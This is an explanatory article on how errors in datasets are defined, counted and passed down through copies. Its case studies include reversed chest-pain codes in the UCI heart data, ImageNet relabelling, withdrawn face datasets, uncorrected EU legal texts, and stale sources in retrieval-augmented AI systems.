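# Auditing and correcting inherited errors in the data that AI systems learn from and look up

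## What counts as an error in a dataset?

A dataset is a collection of records, such as scanned pages, photographs, patient files, or questions with their answers. Developers of AI systems often download a dataset that someone else assembled, sometimes decades earlier and for another purpose, and inherit its mistakes. An audit is a check of some or all of the records to find out how many are wrong. Staff in clinical trials, which test treatments on patients, regularly compare the values in their database with the original hospital documents. Researchers in machine learning, where programs learn from examples, also audit data regularly, but they often estimate the number of wrong records from how a trained program behaves. Before either group can count errors, someone has to decide what counts as one, which depends partly on what the data are for.

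### Training, testing and looking things up

To train a model (the program that learns), a developer shows it many records with their labels. A label is the answer attached to a record, such as "letter" for a scanned page. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines labelling as attaching descriptive information to data without changing the data. So a legible page can have a wrong label, which gives the model a false example. One such example among thousands usually has little effect, but many similar ones can teach the model a false rule.

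Developers test how well a model learned by comparing its answers with the stored labels in an independent set of records, which RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* defines as records the model never saw in training. If a label is wrong, the test penalizes a correct answer and rewards one that repeats the label's mistake. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) documents this problem in two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas. Some of the reference formulas were wrong. Others gave one defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence, so a model with a different but equally good reading was still marked wrong.

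Many AI systems also answer questions using documents they find by searching a collection called a retrieval corpus. These documents need no labels, so an error is a false statement in the text. The error does harm only when a search brings it up, so one inaccurate page on a popular question can matter more than a thousand on questions nobody asks.

### Five ways for a record to be wrong

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of something in the real world. A database entry e is in error when its stored value differs from M(e), the value it ought to hold. This definition works well in the simplest case, where the right value exists and an auditor can enter it. For example, ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of photographs, contains a digital watch with the label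 "stopwatch" (*When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, 2026).

Sometimes none of the available labels is correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, which are typically placeholders for documents held in a depository. Of these pages, 375 are labeled "advertisement". That label is wrong, but none of the other 15 labels fits a placeholder either, so the dataset's maintainers have to delete these pages or add a category.

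Some records fit several categories. A photograph of a telephone beside a lamp has two correct labels, but ImageNet's format allows only one. Larson and Leach call such records mixed and count them as errors, even though the stored label is one of the correct ones, because a single label per page cannot represent them. An auditor checking only whether each label is defensible would count them as correct.

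A dataset can also mislead when every stored value is correct but the documentation is wrong. The heart disease data of the University of California, Irvine, a standard teaching dataset, record each patient's type of chest pain as a number from 1 to 4. The documentation defines 1 as typical angina (the chest pain most characteristic of diseased heart arteries) and 4 as no symptoms. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) shows that the documentation lists these codes in reverse order. In the files from three of the four sites, 93–96% of the patients with code 4 have all three classical features of angina. The error rate from this cause is zero if we count wrong stored values, but 100% if we count values that a reader would misinterpret, because the reversal swaps 2 with 3 as well as 1 with 4. Bhadauria and colleagues sensibly separate errors in documentation from errors in data, but an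 auditor who checked only the stored numbers would find no error in this dataset.

Finally, a statement can be true when someone writes it down and become false later. Bhadauria and colleagues call such data outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a test question about the world's most populous country whose stored answer is still China, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. They selected the questions whose answers can change from five well-known tests, searched the web for current answers, and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers disagreed with the search.

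Those figures need some caution. Human reviewers judged only about 90% of the search results they checked to be accurate. The 64% comes from BoolQ, whose questions take only yes or no for an answer, so random guesses would disagree with the stored answers half the time. Ageing alone is therefore unlikely to explain that number. BoolQ does show how strongly a supplied text can influence a model's answers, since each question comes with a passage. Without the passage, the answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B matched the web search more often than the stored answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, they matched the stored answers more often, by 12.2 points.

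One remedy is to put a date on the answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents 1,913 claims in Japanese whose verdicts all hold as of a stated reference time. A verdict can then be correct for that time even if it is out of date today.

### The reference standard

Nobody can look up M(e) directly, so an auditor checks values against a substitute, either a document or a judgement, called the reference standard. The standard needed depends on the error. To call a label wrong, the auditor needs a competent reading of the record. To decide that a page fits no category, or several, the auditor needs written definitions of all the categories. The auditor can identify wrong documentation only by comparing it with the original study or its raw records, and an outdated statement only by comparing it with a source whose date is known.

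Without a reference standard to show which of two differing values is right, one can report only a rate of discrepancies, not a rate of errors, as Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. *amc* (2025) describes a dataset of astronomy papers whose error rate is unknown because there is no set of papers that several reviewers have classified independently and then discussed until they agreed.

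Errors are easier to identify in clinical trials, because the data come from source records, the original documents behind the values. ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, reproduces the official definition, which includes patients' charts, pharmacy records and readings from wearable sensors. ICH, the international council that writes the guideline on how to run trials, asks for source records that are original, accurate and contemporaneous, meaning made at the time of the observation. Later changes must be traceable. A hospital should report data that match these records or explain any difference. So if the database has a weight of 86 kg, the chart has 68 kg and no one has explained the difference, the auditor knows to correct the database.

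When a photograph of a boar is taken, usually nobody records what the animal is, so an auditor checking the label can only ask another person to look at the picture. If that person disagrees with the first annotator, the auditor has two opinions and no record to settle which is right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a check of this kind that left uncertain cases out of the count, because the verdict depends heavily on who the annotators are.

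Written definitions help, but they also partly determine which labels count as errors. The makers of RVL-CDIP, the collection of tobacco documents, published none, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. They found scanned cheques under both "budget" and "invoice". Cheques were more common under "budget" (8.8% of the pages reviewed, against 3.8%), so the auditors decided they belonged there, which made every cheque under "invoice" an error.

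A chart can also be wrong, since a nurse can misread a scale and write down the wrong number. Auditors can also misread the chart. In *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*, clinics' own staff and a visiting team checked the same 8,919 entries about HIV patients. The staff judged 93% correct and the visitors 92%, but in the 12 entries for date of death, the staff found no errors and the visitors found four.

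### Error rate, precision, recall and confidence interval

Suppose a dataset holds 40,000 scanned pages. An auditor draws 100 at random and checks each one against written definitions. A program also flags any of those 100 pages whose labels look wrong.

| | Label wrong | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The error rate is the number of wrong records divided by the number inspected, here 10/100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong, here 6/15, or 40%. Recall is the share of wrong records that the program flagged, here 6/10, or 60%. The program flagged 15% of the records. The error rate equals this flagged share times precision, divided by recall: 0.15 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.10. Calculating the error rate from the flagged share therefore requires both precision and recall.

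Another random hundred would probably contain eight wrong labels, or thirteen, rather than exactly ten. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. With p for the error rate in the sample and n for the number of records inspected, a common version, the 95% Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

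For p = 0.10 and n = 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, or roughly 2,200 to 7,000 wrong labels in the whole dataset. If many auditors each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

Precision and recall are calculated from fewer records, so their intervals are wider, at 20% to 64% for precision and 31% to 83% for recall. Pattabhi used the same formula for a sample of published papers on the heart data. Of the 32 papers that stated whether a type of chest pain raises or lowers risk, 25 contradicted the corrected key (78%, with an interval from 61% to 89%). The interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for an auditor's misjudgments of pages or a sample that was not random.

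### The same errors, different rates

Suppose each of the 100 pages has five stored values: the label, a date, an author, and two that the computer fills in automatically. The only errors are ten wrong labels. The error rate is then 10% per record, but 2% per value (10/500). If the auditor leaves out the automatic values, which nobody really inspected, the rate per value is 3.3% (10/300).

*Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of the clinical data managers' handbook of good practice, describes two hypothetical firms that find the same 10 errors in the same database. One includes the automatic fields and divides by 100,000, while the other excludes them, divides by 50,000, and reports twice the rate. The handbook also leaves other questions open, such as whether a date with the wrong month and the wrong year contains one error or two. Garza and colleagues report pooled error rates from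 0.14% for data that two people typed in independently to 6.57% for data copied from medical records. They warn that counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

The choice between counting values and counting records can matter far more than that. In *The impact of data quality monitoring of a multicenter prospective registry*, auditors of a register of heart implants found 125 errors among 13,800 values, a rate of 0.9%. But those values came from only 200 patients' records, so as many as 125 of the 200 records may contain an error.

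Error rates also depend on whether blank entries count as errors. *Quality of data collection in a large HIV observational clinic database* reports that 3% of the entries for treatment side effects were incorrect, and 52% were either incorrect or missing. Some auditors avoid the problem by reporting the categories separately. *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data* describes a scheme with separate codes for minor errors, major errors, missing values, and values in the database that have no counterpart in the chart. Auditors also need a rule for doubtful cases. The error rate for RVL-CDIP is 10.5%, or 11.5% if it includes the pages on which the auditors could not decide.

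### Random and systematic errors

Two datasets can have the same error rate but harm a model to very different degrees. Suppose a dataset sorts documents into 16 categories and one letter in ten has the wrong label. If the mistakes are random, each of the 15 wrong labels gets about 0.7% of the letters, and the correct label outnumbers any one of them by more than a hundred to one. A model that trains on enough pages will still learn what a letter looks like. Now suppose the mistakes are systematic, and all the mislabeled letters are labeled "memo". These are probably the letters that look most like memos. Among letters that resemble memos, the wrong label may even be the majority, in which case the model learns to label such letters as memos.

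Errors in real datasets tend to be systematic. MIT's lecture *Label Errors* (2024) gives the example of photographs in which many boars are labeled "pig", but no missiles or keyboards are. The lecture also warns that results showing that models learn well despite many wrong labels assume random mistakes and usually do not carry over to real data. In RVL-CDIP, 84% of the pages that Larson and Leach moved out of the "letter" category were memos.

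Systematic errors can also go unnoticed in test scores. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only about 90%, and that ceiling is a sign that something is wrong. The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, but a model that classified every page correctly would score only about 91%, even with full credit for the pages that fit two categories. The top-scoring model must therefore match most of the wrong labels, presumably because its training data contained the same mistakes.

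## How do errors survive for decades and spread into copies?

The documentation for the heart disease data from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), has had the chest-pain codes in reverse since at least 1990. Anyone who tabulated disease rates by chest-pain code could have noticed the problem. If the documented codes were right, 72.9% of patients without symptoms at Cleveland, one of the four sites, would have coronary artery disease, compared with 30.4% of those with typical angina, who should be at higher risk. Pattabhi traced the error back to the original study and forward into copies of the data and published papers.

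### Proving that the codes are reversed

An odd pattern doesn't prove an error, because the patients could be unusual. All 303 people in the Cleveland file had come for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, and doctors probably refer a patient without chest pain only when other findings suggest disease. Pattabhi therefore compared the file with the study the Cleveland doctors published in 1986. Both have the same number of patients, and their counts of patients with one, two or three diseased arteries match exactly.

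One table in that study gives the percentage of patients with each of four types of pain, separately for men and women with and without the disease, for a total of 16 percentages. Under the documented meaning of the codes, none of the 16 matches the UCI file. If we reverse the codes, replacing each k with 5 − k, 15 match. The remaining cell gives 27% of 34 patients, which must be an error in the 1986 table, because nine patients would be 26% and ten would be 29%. None of the other 23 ways to assign the four pain types to the four codes matches more than nine cells.

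The 1986 study also contains a logistic regression, a formula for a patient's probability of disease, p. With x for the type of pain, from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain, the published formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.29 + 0.07\,\text{age} - 0.85\,\text{sex} - 1.10\,x.$$

The negative coefficient of x means the risk falls with each step away from typical angina. When Pattabhi fitted the same formula to the UCI file with the codes as stored, the pain coefficient was +1.10 and the constant was −7.77. Replacing k with 5 − k reproduced all four published numbers to two decimals.

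The evidence for the other three sites is more direct. Their raw files record the three classical features of angina: pain that is behind the breastbone, brought on by exertion, and relieved by rest. Nearly all patients with code 4 have all three features, whereas 10 of the 11 Budapest patients with code 1 have none. The raw Cleveland file is corrupted and lacks these fields, so the case for Cleveland rests on the 1986 study alone. But 15 matching cells and four matching coefficients are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

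### From one file to many copies

In March 1990 John Gennari prepared a version of the Cleveland data that used words instead of numbers. He wrote "angina" for code 1 and "asympt" for code 4, so the wrong reading was already in circulation. It also entered Statlog (Heart), which consists of 270 rows of the Cleveland file with the same codes, although it looks like a separate dataset.

Later copies kept the wrong labels. Pattabhi found them in OpenML and PMLB (Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks), two collections that researchers use to compare algorithms. PMLB subtracts 1 from every code and documents 0 as typical angina, so the same mistake remains under different numbers. On Kaggle, a site where anyone can share a dataset, two copies with 290,000 and 112,000 downloads replace the codes with words, so their users no longer see a code they could look up and question.

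The most downloaded copy that Pattabhi checked, with 386,000 downloads, is wrong in a different way. Its maker swapped the two end codes, left the middle two in their old order, and reversed the outcome column, so that 1 means a healthy patient. Correcting this copy with the rule that works for the UCI file will introduce a new error. The copy also has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients.

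To see how researchers had interpreted the column, Pattabhi searched for papers that explain models of these data with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each variable raises or lowers a prediction. Pattabhi drew 150 of the 230 eligible records at random, and 124 of those were readable. They include the 32 papers mentioned earlier that state a direction of risk, 25 of them wrongly. The documentation accounts for 22 of the 25 errors, and the other three have different causes, such as the reversed outcome column.

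Nine of the 22 papers also give a medical explanation for the backward result. Dave, Naik and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". Others argued that many serious heart conditions cause few symptoms. Clinical explanations are apparently easy to find for either direction, so a plausible one is weak evidence that a finding is real. Seven papers got the direction right, but two of them seem to have done so because a misread code and a reversed outcome cancelled out. None of the 124 papers identified the reversal, not even one from 2026 that audits the same data for a different fault.

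The share of wrong statements is probably lower in the wider literature, because the search required the word "asymptomatic", which favoured papers that discuss that category. The classification of the papers is also somewhat uncertain. The AI model Claude made the first pass, and Pattabhi's later reading matched it on 42 of 50 papers.

### Why the scores did not react

Researchers usually judge a model of these data by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A model below 0.5 gives the higher score to the patient without the disease more often than not.

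Reversing the codes does not change the AUC of a logistic regression. The two versions of the 1986 formula are the same formula in different notation, because −1.10(5 − k) = −5.50 + 1.10k. Refitting changes the constant by 5.50 and flips the sign of the coefficient, so every patient gets the same probability as before. Pattabhi got an AUC of 0.903 with the codes in either order. For random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the AUC changed by at most 0.002. These programs receive the codes, not the words "typical angina", so comparing their accuracy could not have exposed the mistake.

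A language model does take the words as input, and it interprets them using medical knowledge from its training. Pattabhi described each Cleveland patient in a short text that gave only age, sex and type of chest pain, and asked three small language models whether the patient had the disease.

| AUC on the short description | Documented labels | No chest-pain information | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
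| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.637 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.626 | 0.779 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

The wrong labels lowered the models' AUC by 0.12 to 0.33. Qwen and Llama did worse with the wrong labels than with no information about the pain. When the description included all 13 variables, the loss shrank to between 0.002 and 0.077, since the models could use the other variables.

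The experiment was small, with one prompt format and 303 patients, and Pattabhi did not repeat it on the Hungarian data as planned. Qwen and Phi also answered "no" for almost every patient on the short description, so their AUCs reflect how they ranked very small probabilities. Still, the result suggests an easy check. If a language model ranks patients worse with a column than without it, someone should look at that column's documentation.

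Models can even score well when researchers have completely misunderstood the task. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, who help run the UCI collection, describe an example from its liver disorder data in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024). The last column only marks which rows belong to the training set and which to the test set, but many highly cited papers mistook it for the diagnosis and trained models to predict it.

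### ImageNet's labels from 2012

Nobody knew about the errors in the heart data, but researchers have published corrections to ImageNet for years. The part used for testing contains 50,000 photographs, each labeled in 2012 with one of 1,000 categories. Most researchers still report accuracy measured against the original labels, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

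Researchers probably keep using labels they know are faulty largely so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. An accuracy of 88% means little without other scores to compare it with, and those come from a decade of papers that used the 2012 labels. A researcher who switches to better labels has to rerun the older models or give up the comparison. The corrected versions also conflict with one another, so there is no obvious one to switch to.

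Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch. ImageNet's makers had collected pictures with search queries and then asked crowd workers to confirm a suggested label. The new team started from the pictures instead. Seven annotators, trained in-house but not experts in animals or plants, labelled related categories together, in 97 groups, so that someone labelling snakes could compare similar species. Before labelling a category, they looked through its photographs and wrote a definition, because the official names are often misleading. The category "ear, spike, capitulum", which should hold heads of grain, mostly contains corn. Software suggested objects and likely labels, which the annotators could accept or reject. The team sometimes gave several annotators the same photographs without telling them, to compare their answers.

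The team had wrongly assumed that earlier research on ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance. At first the annotators had to label every visible object, and in a photograph of a fountain they found a T-shirt and a sock that nobody could recognise without zooming in. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Other questions came up during the work, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face, and the team added special tags for drawings, toys and reflections.

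The annotators also made more mistakes than expected. On a set of difficult photographs where the AI model GPT-4o gave a different answer from theirs, they accepted the model's answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues therefore started rechecking photographs that were already labelled, using the finished guidelines and suggestions from stronger models. This work is still under way, but they expect only small changes.

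The results so far divide the wrong labels into three groups:

| | Photographs | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct label, and the 2012 label differs | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several correct labels, none of them the 2012 label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |
| Total | 6,036 | 12.1% |

The headline figure of about 12% includes photographs for which no available label was correct. Without them, the figure is 8.3%. Another problem is that a third of all photographs have several correct labels, a higher share than in any earlier relabelling, partly because the annotators began by labelling everything they could find.

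With the new labels, three large models that process both text and images gain 5 to 6 percentage points in accuracy. Some of that gain comes from accepting any of several labels as correct. But models trained directly on ImageNet are scored the same way and gain at most 1.2 points. The best of them, EVA-02, rises from 91.33% to 91.38%.

The published figures for EVA-02 show why its score hardly moves. Of the 48,114 photographs that fit at least one category, it matched the 2012 label on about 43,940. Under the new labels, it gets 42,570 of the photographs with correct 2012 labels right, so at most that many of the matches can be on those photographs. It must therefore have given the wrong 2012 label at least 1,370 times, on about a third of the 4,150 photographs whose 2012 label was wrong. Like the best model on the tobacco documents, it presumably learned these mistakes from its training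 data. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was 18.8 points under the old labels and is 13.7 under the new ones.

### Test sets derived from ImageNet

A derived dataset is one built from the records, labels or categories of an earlier one. Some datasets derived from ImageNet reuse its photographs along with every wrong label. Others contain new photographs but keep ImageNet's categories, including pairs that nobody can tell apart, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong in six test sets with new photographs, without relabelling any of the photographs.

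They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the photographs on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer contradicts the new labels 4.74% of the time, which serves as the rate at which the two models are wrong together. On ImageNet-V2, whose makers closely imitated the original collection process, the models agree on 6,801 of 10,000 photographs, and their shared answer contradicts the stored label on 11.15% of these. If the models are wrong together as often as before, they account for 4.74 points, and wrong stored labels account for the rest:

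$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6801 \approx 436.$$

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out the wrong labels among the 3,199 photographs on which the models disagree. The table gives their figures for all six test sets and also shows the bound as a share of all photographs.

| Test set | Photographs | Both models agree | Answer contradicts new ImageNet labels | Answer contradicts stored labels | Wrong labels, at least | Share of all photographs |
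|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

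The ImageNet rate varies from row to row because each comparison uses only the categories that the test set contains.

The fourth column measures how often the models contradict *corrected* labels, so it estimates the models' mistakes, not ImageNet's. The rates in the fifth column are 1.7 to 5.8 times those in the fourth, but Volkov and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that derived test sets amplify ImageNet's errors. ImageNet's own labels have an error rate of about 12%, and all the lower bounds in the last column are well below that. The derived sets may well have more errors than these minimums, but we can't tell from the ratios whether they have more than ImageNet.

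The lower bound also assumes that the two models are wrong together equally often on both datasets. This is reasonable for ImageNet-V2 but doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that an image classifier got wrong, and for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. On ImageNet itself, GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate on toys, drawings and other depictions than on single-label photographs overall, and SigLIP2-g was 3.8 points less accurate. If the models make more shared mistakes on harder pictures, the formula counts the extra mistakes as wrong labels, and the lower bound can be too high.

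The two comparisons also differ in that the new ImageNet labels accept any correct answer, while the derived test sets generally store one label per picture. If a picture of a desk and a lamp is labeled "desk" and both models answer "lamp", the method records an error even though the label is right. So the figures are better evidence that stored labels are wrong or incomplete than of how many are wrong.

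### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset is the most drastic step its makers can take to address a problem. In two well-known cases from April 2019, Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of faces collected from the web, and Duke University researchers removed DukeMTMC, video recordings of people on the university's campus. The reasons were ethical, mainly that the people shown had not consented, so these cases are not evidence about label errors, but they show how far the effects of the original makers' decision extend.

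*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined a 20% sample of the papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their derivatives. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, it counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, mostly through derived datasets. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two file-sharing sites, five derived datasets still contained its photographs, and 20 online code repositories offered models trained on it. The MS-Celeb-1M licence prohibited sharing the data or anything derived from them, but it had disappeared along with Microsoft's web page.

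Some derived datasets existed because someone had removed errors from the original. MS-Celeb-1M had many wrong labels, and five of its derivatives were cleaned-up versions. This gave researchers a good technical reason to prefer a derivative, and withdrawing the original didn't remove that reason.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined how the makers of six datasets withdrew all or part of them. The web pages for three, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, gave no explanation. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Even so, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets built from Tiny Images, remained in use. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

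More recent sources suggest that little has changed. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that the original makers no longer distribute most of the prominent face datasets, but that others often do, even though leading conferences now warn against using withdrawn data. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for hiding people's identity in photographs, uses a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M seven years after the withdrawal. It names the source and acknowledges the criticism, so these researchers evidently knew about the problem and used the data anyway.

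Papers can also remain available after the dataset they used is gone. A Kaggle user assembled photographs of children from websites about autism, and researchers trained models on them to recognise autistic children. Springer Nature decided to retract 38 such papers, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The dataset is no longer on Kaggle, but Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that several papers from other publishers remain available without a retraction.

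### Copies without a record of their origin

An error can be corrected in one place and remain in every copy made earlier. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws as separate documents and leaves the original text as it was. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 2,082 of these corrections in a collection of EU law that developers use to train language models. In 1,989 cases (95.5%), the collection still had the uncorrected wording. For example, the uncorrected French text of one directive requires employers to keep certain records for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. Of 100 such errors drawn at random, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law.

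The same happens in science. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted, and that the collection doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and checking in this study, and Gracia had to revise the search method for the legal texts after it failed a first test. It is also unclear how much harm these errors do in training. A model trained on legal texts that included this collection did not prefer the uncorrected wordings any more than a comparable model without that training.

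These corrections have an official source, but often a dataset comes with no record of its origin, or provenance, so nobody can say what a correct value would be. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets about stroke and diabetes. Neither includes a record of when, where, why or how the data were collected. The researchers found 125 published studies that used them to build models for predicting patients' health. Three of the models showed signs of use in clinical practice, and 86 review articles cited the studies.

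The data look suspicious even without a source to check them against. They contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). Some papers gave their own origin for the data: two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, another the World Health Organization, and another a consulting firm's records. When Gibson and a colleague questioned one paper, its author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven in all, according to the researchers' university, QUT (2026).

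The author's reply shows how people can treat repeated use of a dataset as a substitute for checking it. Each new paper makes the dataset look more established, although perhaps nobody who wrote the 25 papers checked where the data came from. Reviews that cite the papers add to the effect, because their readers are another step removed from the data. A dataset's popularity is therefore not evidence that its errors would have been found by now, even when it has had more than a million page views, as the heart data have.

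When documentation is missing, software can sometimes establish that one dataset copies another. *Dataset Collections* (2026) applied perceptual hashing to public datasets of three-dimensional medical scans and found widespread reuse across them. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image's content, designed so that a resized or converted copy gets a similar code. The researchers published about 526,000 codes so that others can check their own data. An auditor can use them to find where else a faulty scan has ended up, but not to determine which copy has the correct label.

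### Nobody in charge

Even when someone can prove that a dataset contains an error, it may be unclear who should correct it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that people often stop maintaining a dataset once they have released it. Longjohn and colleagues would like repositories to require a named contact for every dataset, because the makers often lose touch with it. Some repository operators see their role purely as storage and don't review what people upload. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe the origin of their data, and that the stroke and diabetes datasets do not violate its terms.

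The makers of a dataset also cannot easily warn its users. None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier like those journals assign to articles. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper had used. They also know of no systematic way to find all the datasets derived from a given one, so even a conscientious maker has no list of people to notify.

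The documentation for the German Credit data, another UCI dataset, mixes up or misdescribes the codes of eight variables, such as whether a borrower owns or rents a home. An outside statistician, Ulrike Groemping, tracked down the original papers, worked out the correct codes and donated a corrected version to UCI in 2019. It entered the collection as a separate dataset under a new name, and Longjohn and colleagues report that the faulty 1994 version has remained the widely used one. The heart data need only a few corrected lines of documentation, but the maintainers of the UCI page, OpenML, PMLB and each Kaggle copy would all have to make the change separately.

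## What happens when an AI system looks up facts in a faulty source?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval corpus, before it answers. The corpus is a copy of its sources, so an error can remain there after it has been corrected in the source. How often the error reaches users depends on how often searches return the faulty text and how often the model bases its answer on it.

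### From document to answer

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Software converts each document, such as a web page or a scanned article, into plain text.
2. It splits the text into passages of a paragraph or so. For each passage it computes an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The passages and their embeddings make up the index.
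3. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
4. In many systems, another model then puts the most relevant of these passages first.
5. The language model receives the question together with the best passages and writes an answer.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built systems of this kind for English Wikipedia. The systems fetch 15 to 20 passages per search.

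A document can be wrong from the start, but each step between the document and the AI system's answer can also add an error. Converting a page to text can scramble it. Splitting the text into passages can separate a statement from the date or warning that qualifies it. For example, a paragraph from page six of a retracted paper won't include the retraction notice on page one. The search can return a passage about the wrong person, and all the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested frequently confused people or things with the same name. The model can also misread a correct passage.

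Correcting the source doesn't change the index. If an editor fixes a Wikipedia article on 1 March and the developer next rebuilds the index on 1 June, users can get the old sentence for three more months. If the model also learned the old sentence in training, it keeps that version until the developer trains a new model.

Errors can stay in a source for years. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations remained for a median of 3.68 years before editors removed them or added a warning to the article's text. Editors tended to act sooner if a bot had flagged the citation, and later if researchers had cited the paper often.

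### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error can enter at the first step even when every document is correct. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that probably stands for scanning electron microscopy, a real technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that in a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that reads straight across the page joins the two.

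The phrase has a second likely origin. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, described both origins and tried to find when language models picked the phrase up. They gave each model a snippet of the original papers and looked at how it continued the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

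Snoswell and colleagues concluded from what they knew about each model's training data that the phrase most likely came in through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The Mozilla Foundation reports that Common Crawl deliberately does little filtering so that its users can decide what to remove. The route isn't certain, because developers keep the exact training data secret. The test also shows only that the models had learned the phrase, not how often they would produce it when someone asks about microscopes, since the snippets came from the original papers.

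By April 2025 the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in 22 papers. The publisher Elsevier at first defended one of them, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used it for cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. A system that searches the scientific literature can therefore find the phrase in journal articles as well as in bad scans. Deleting every page that contains it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

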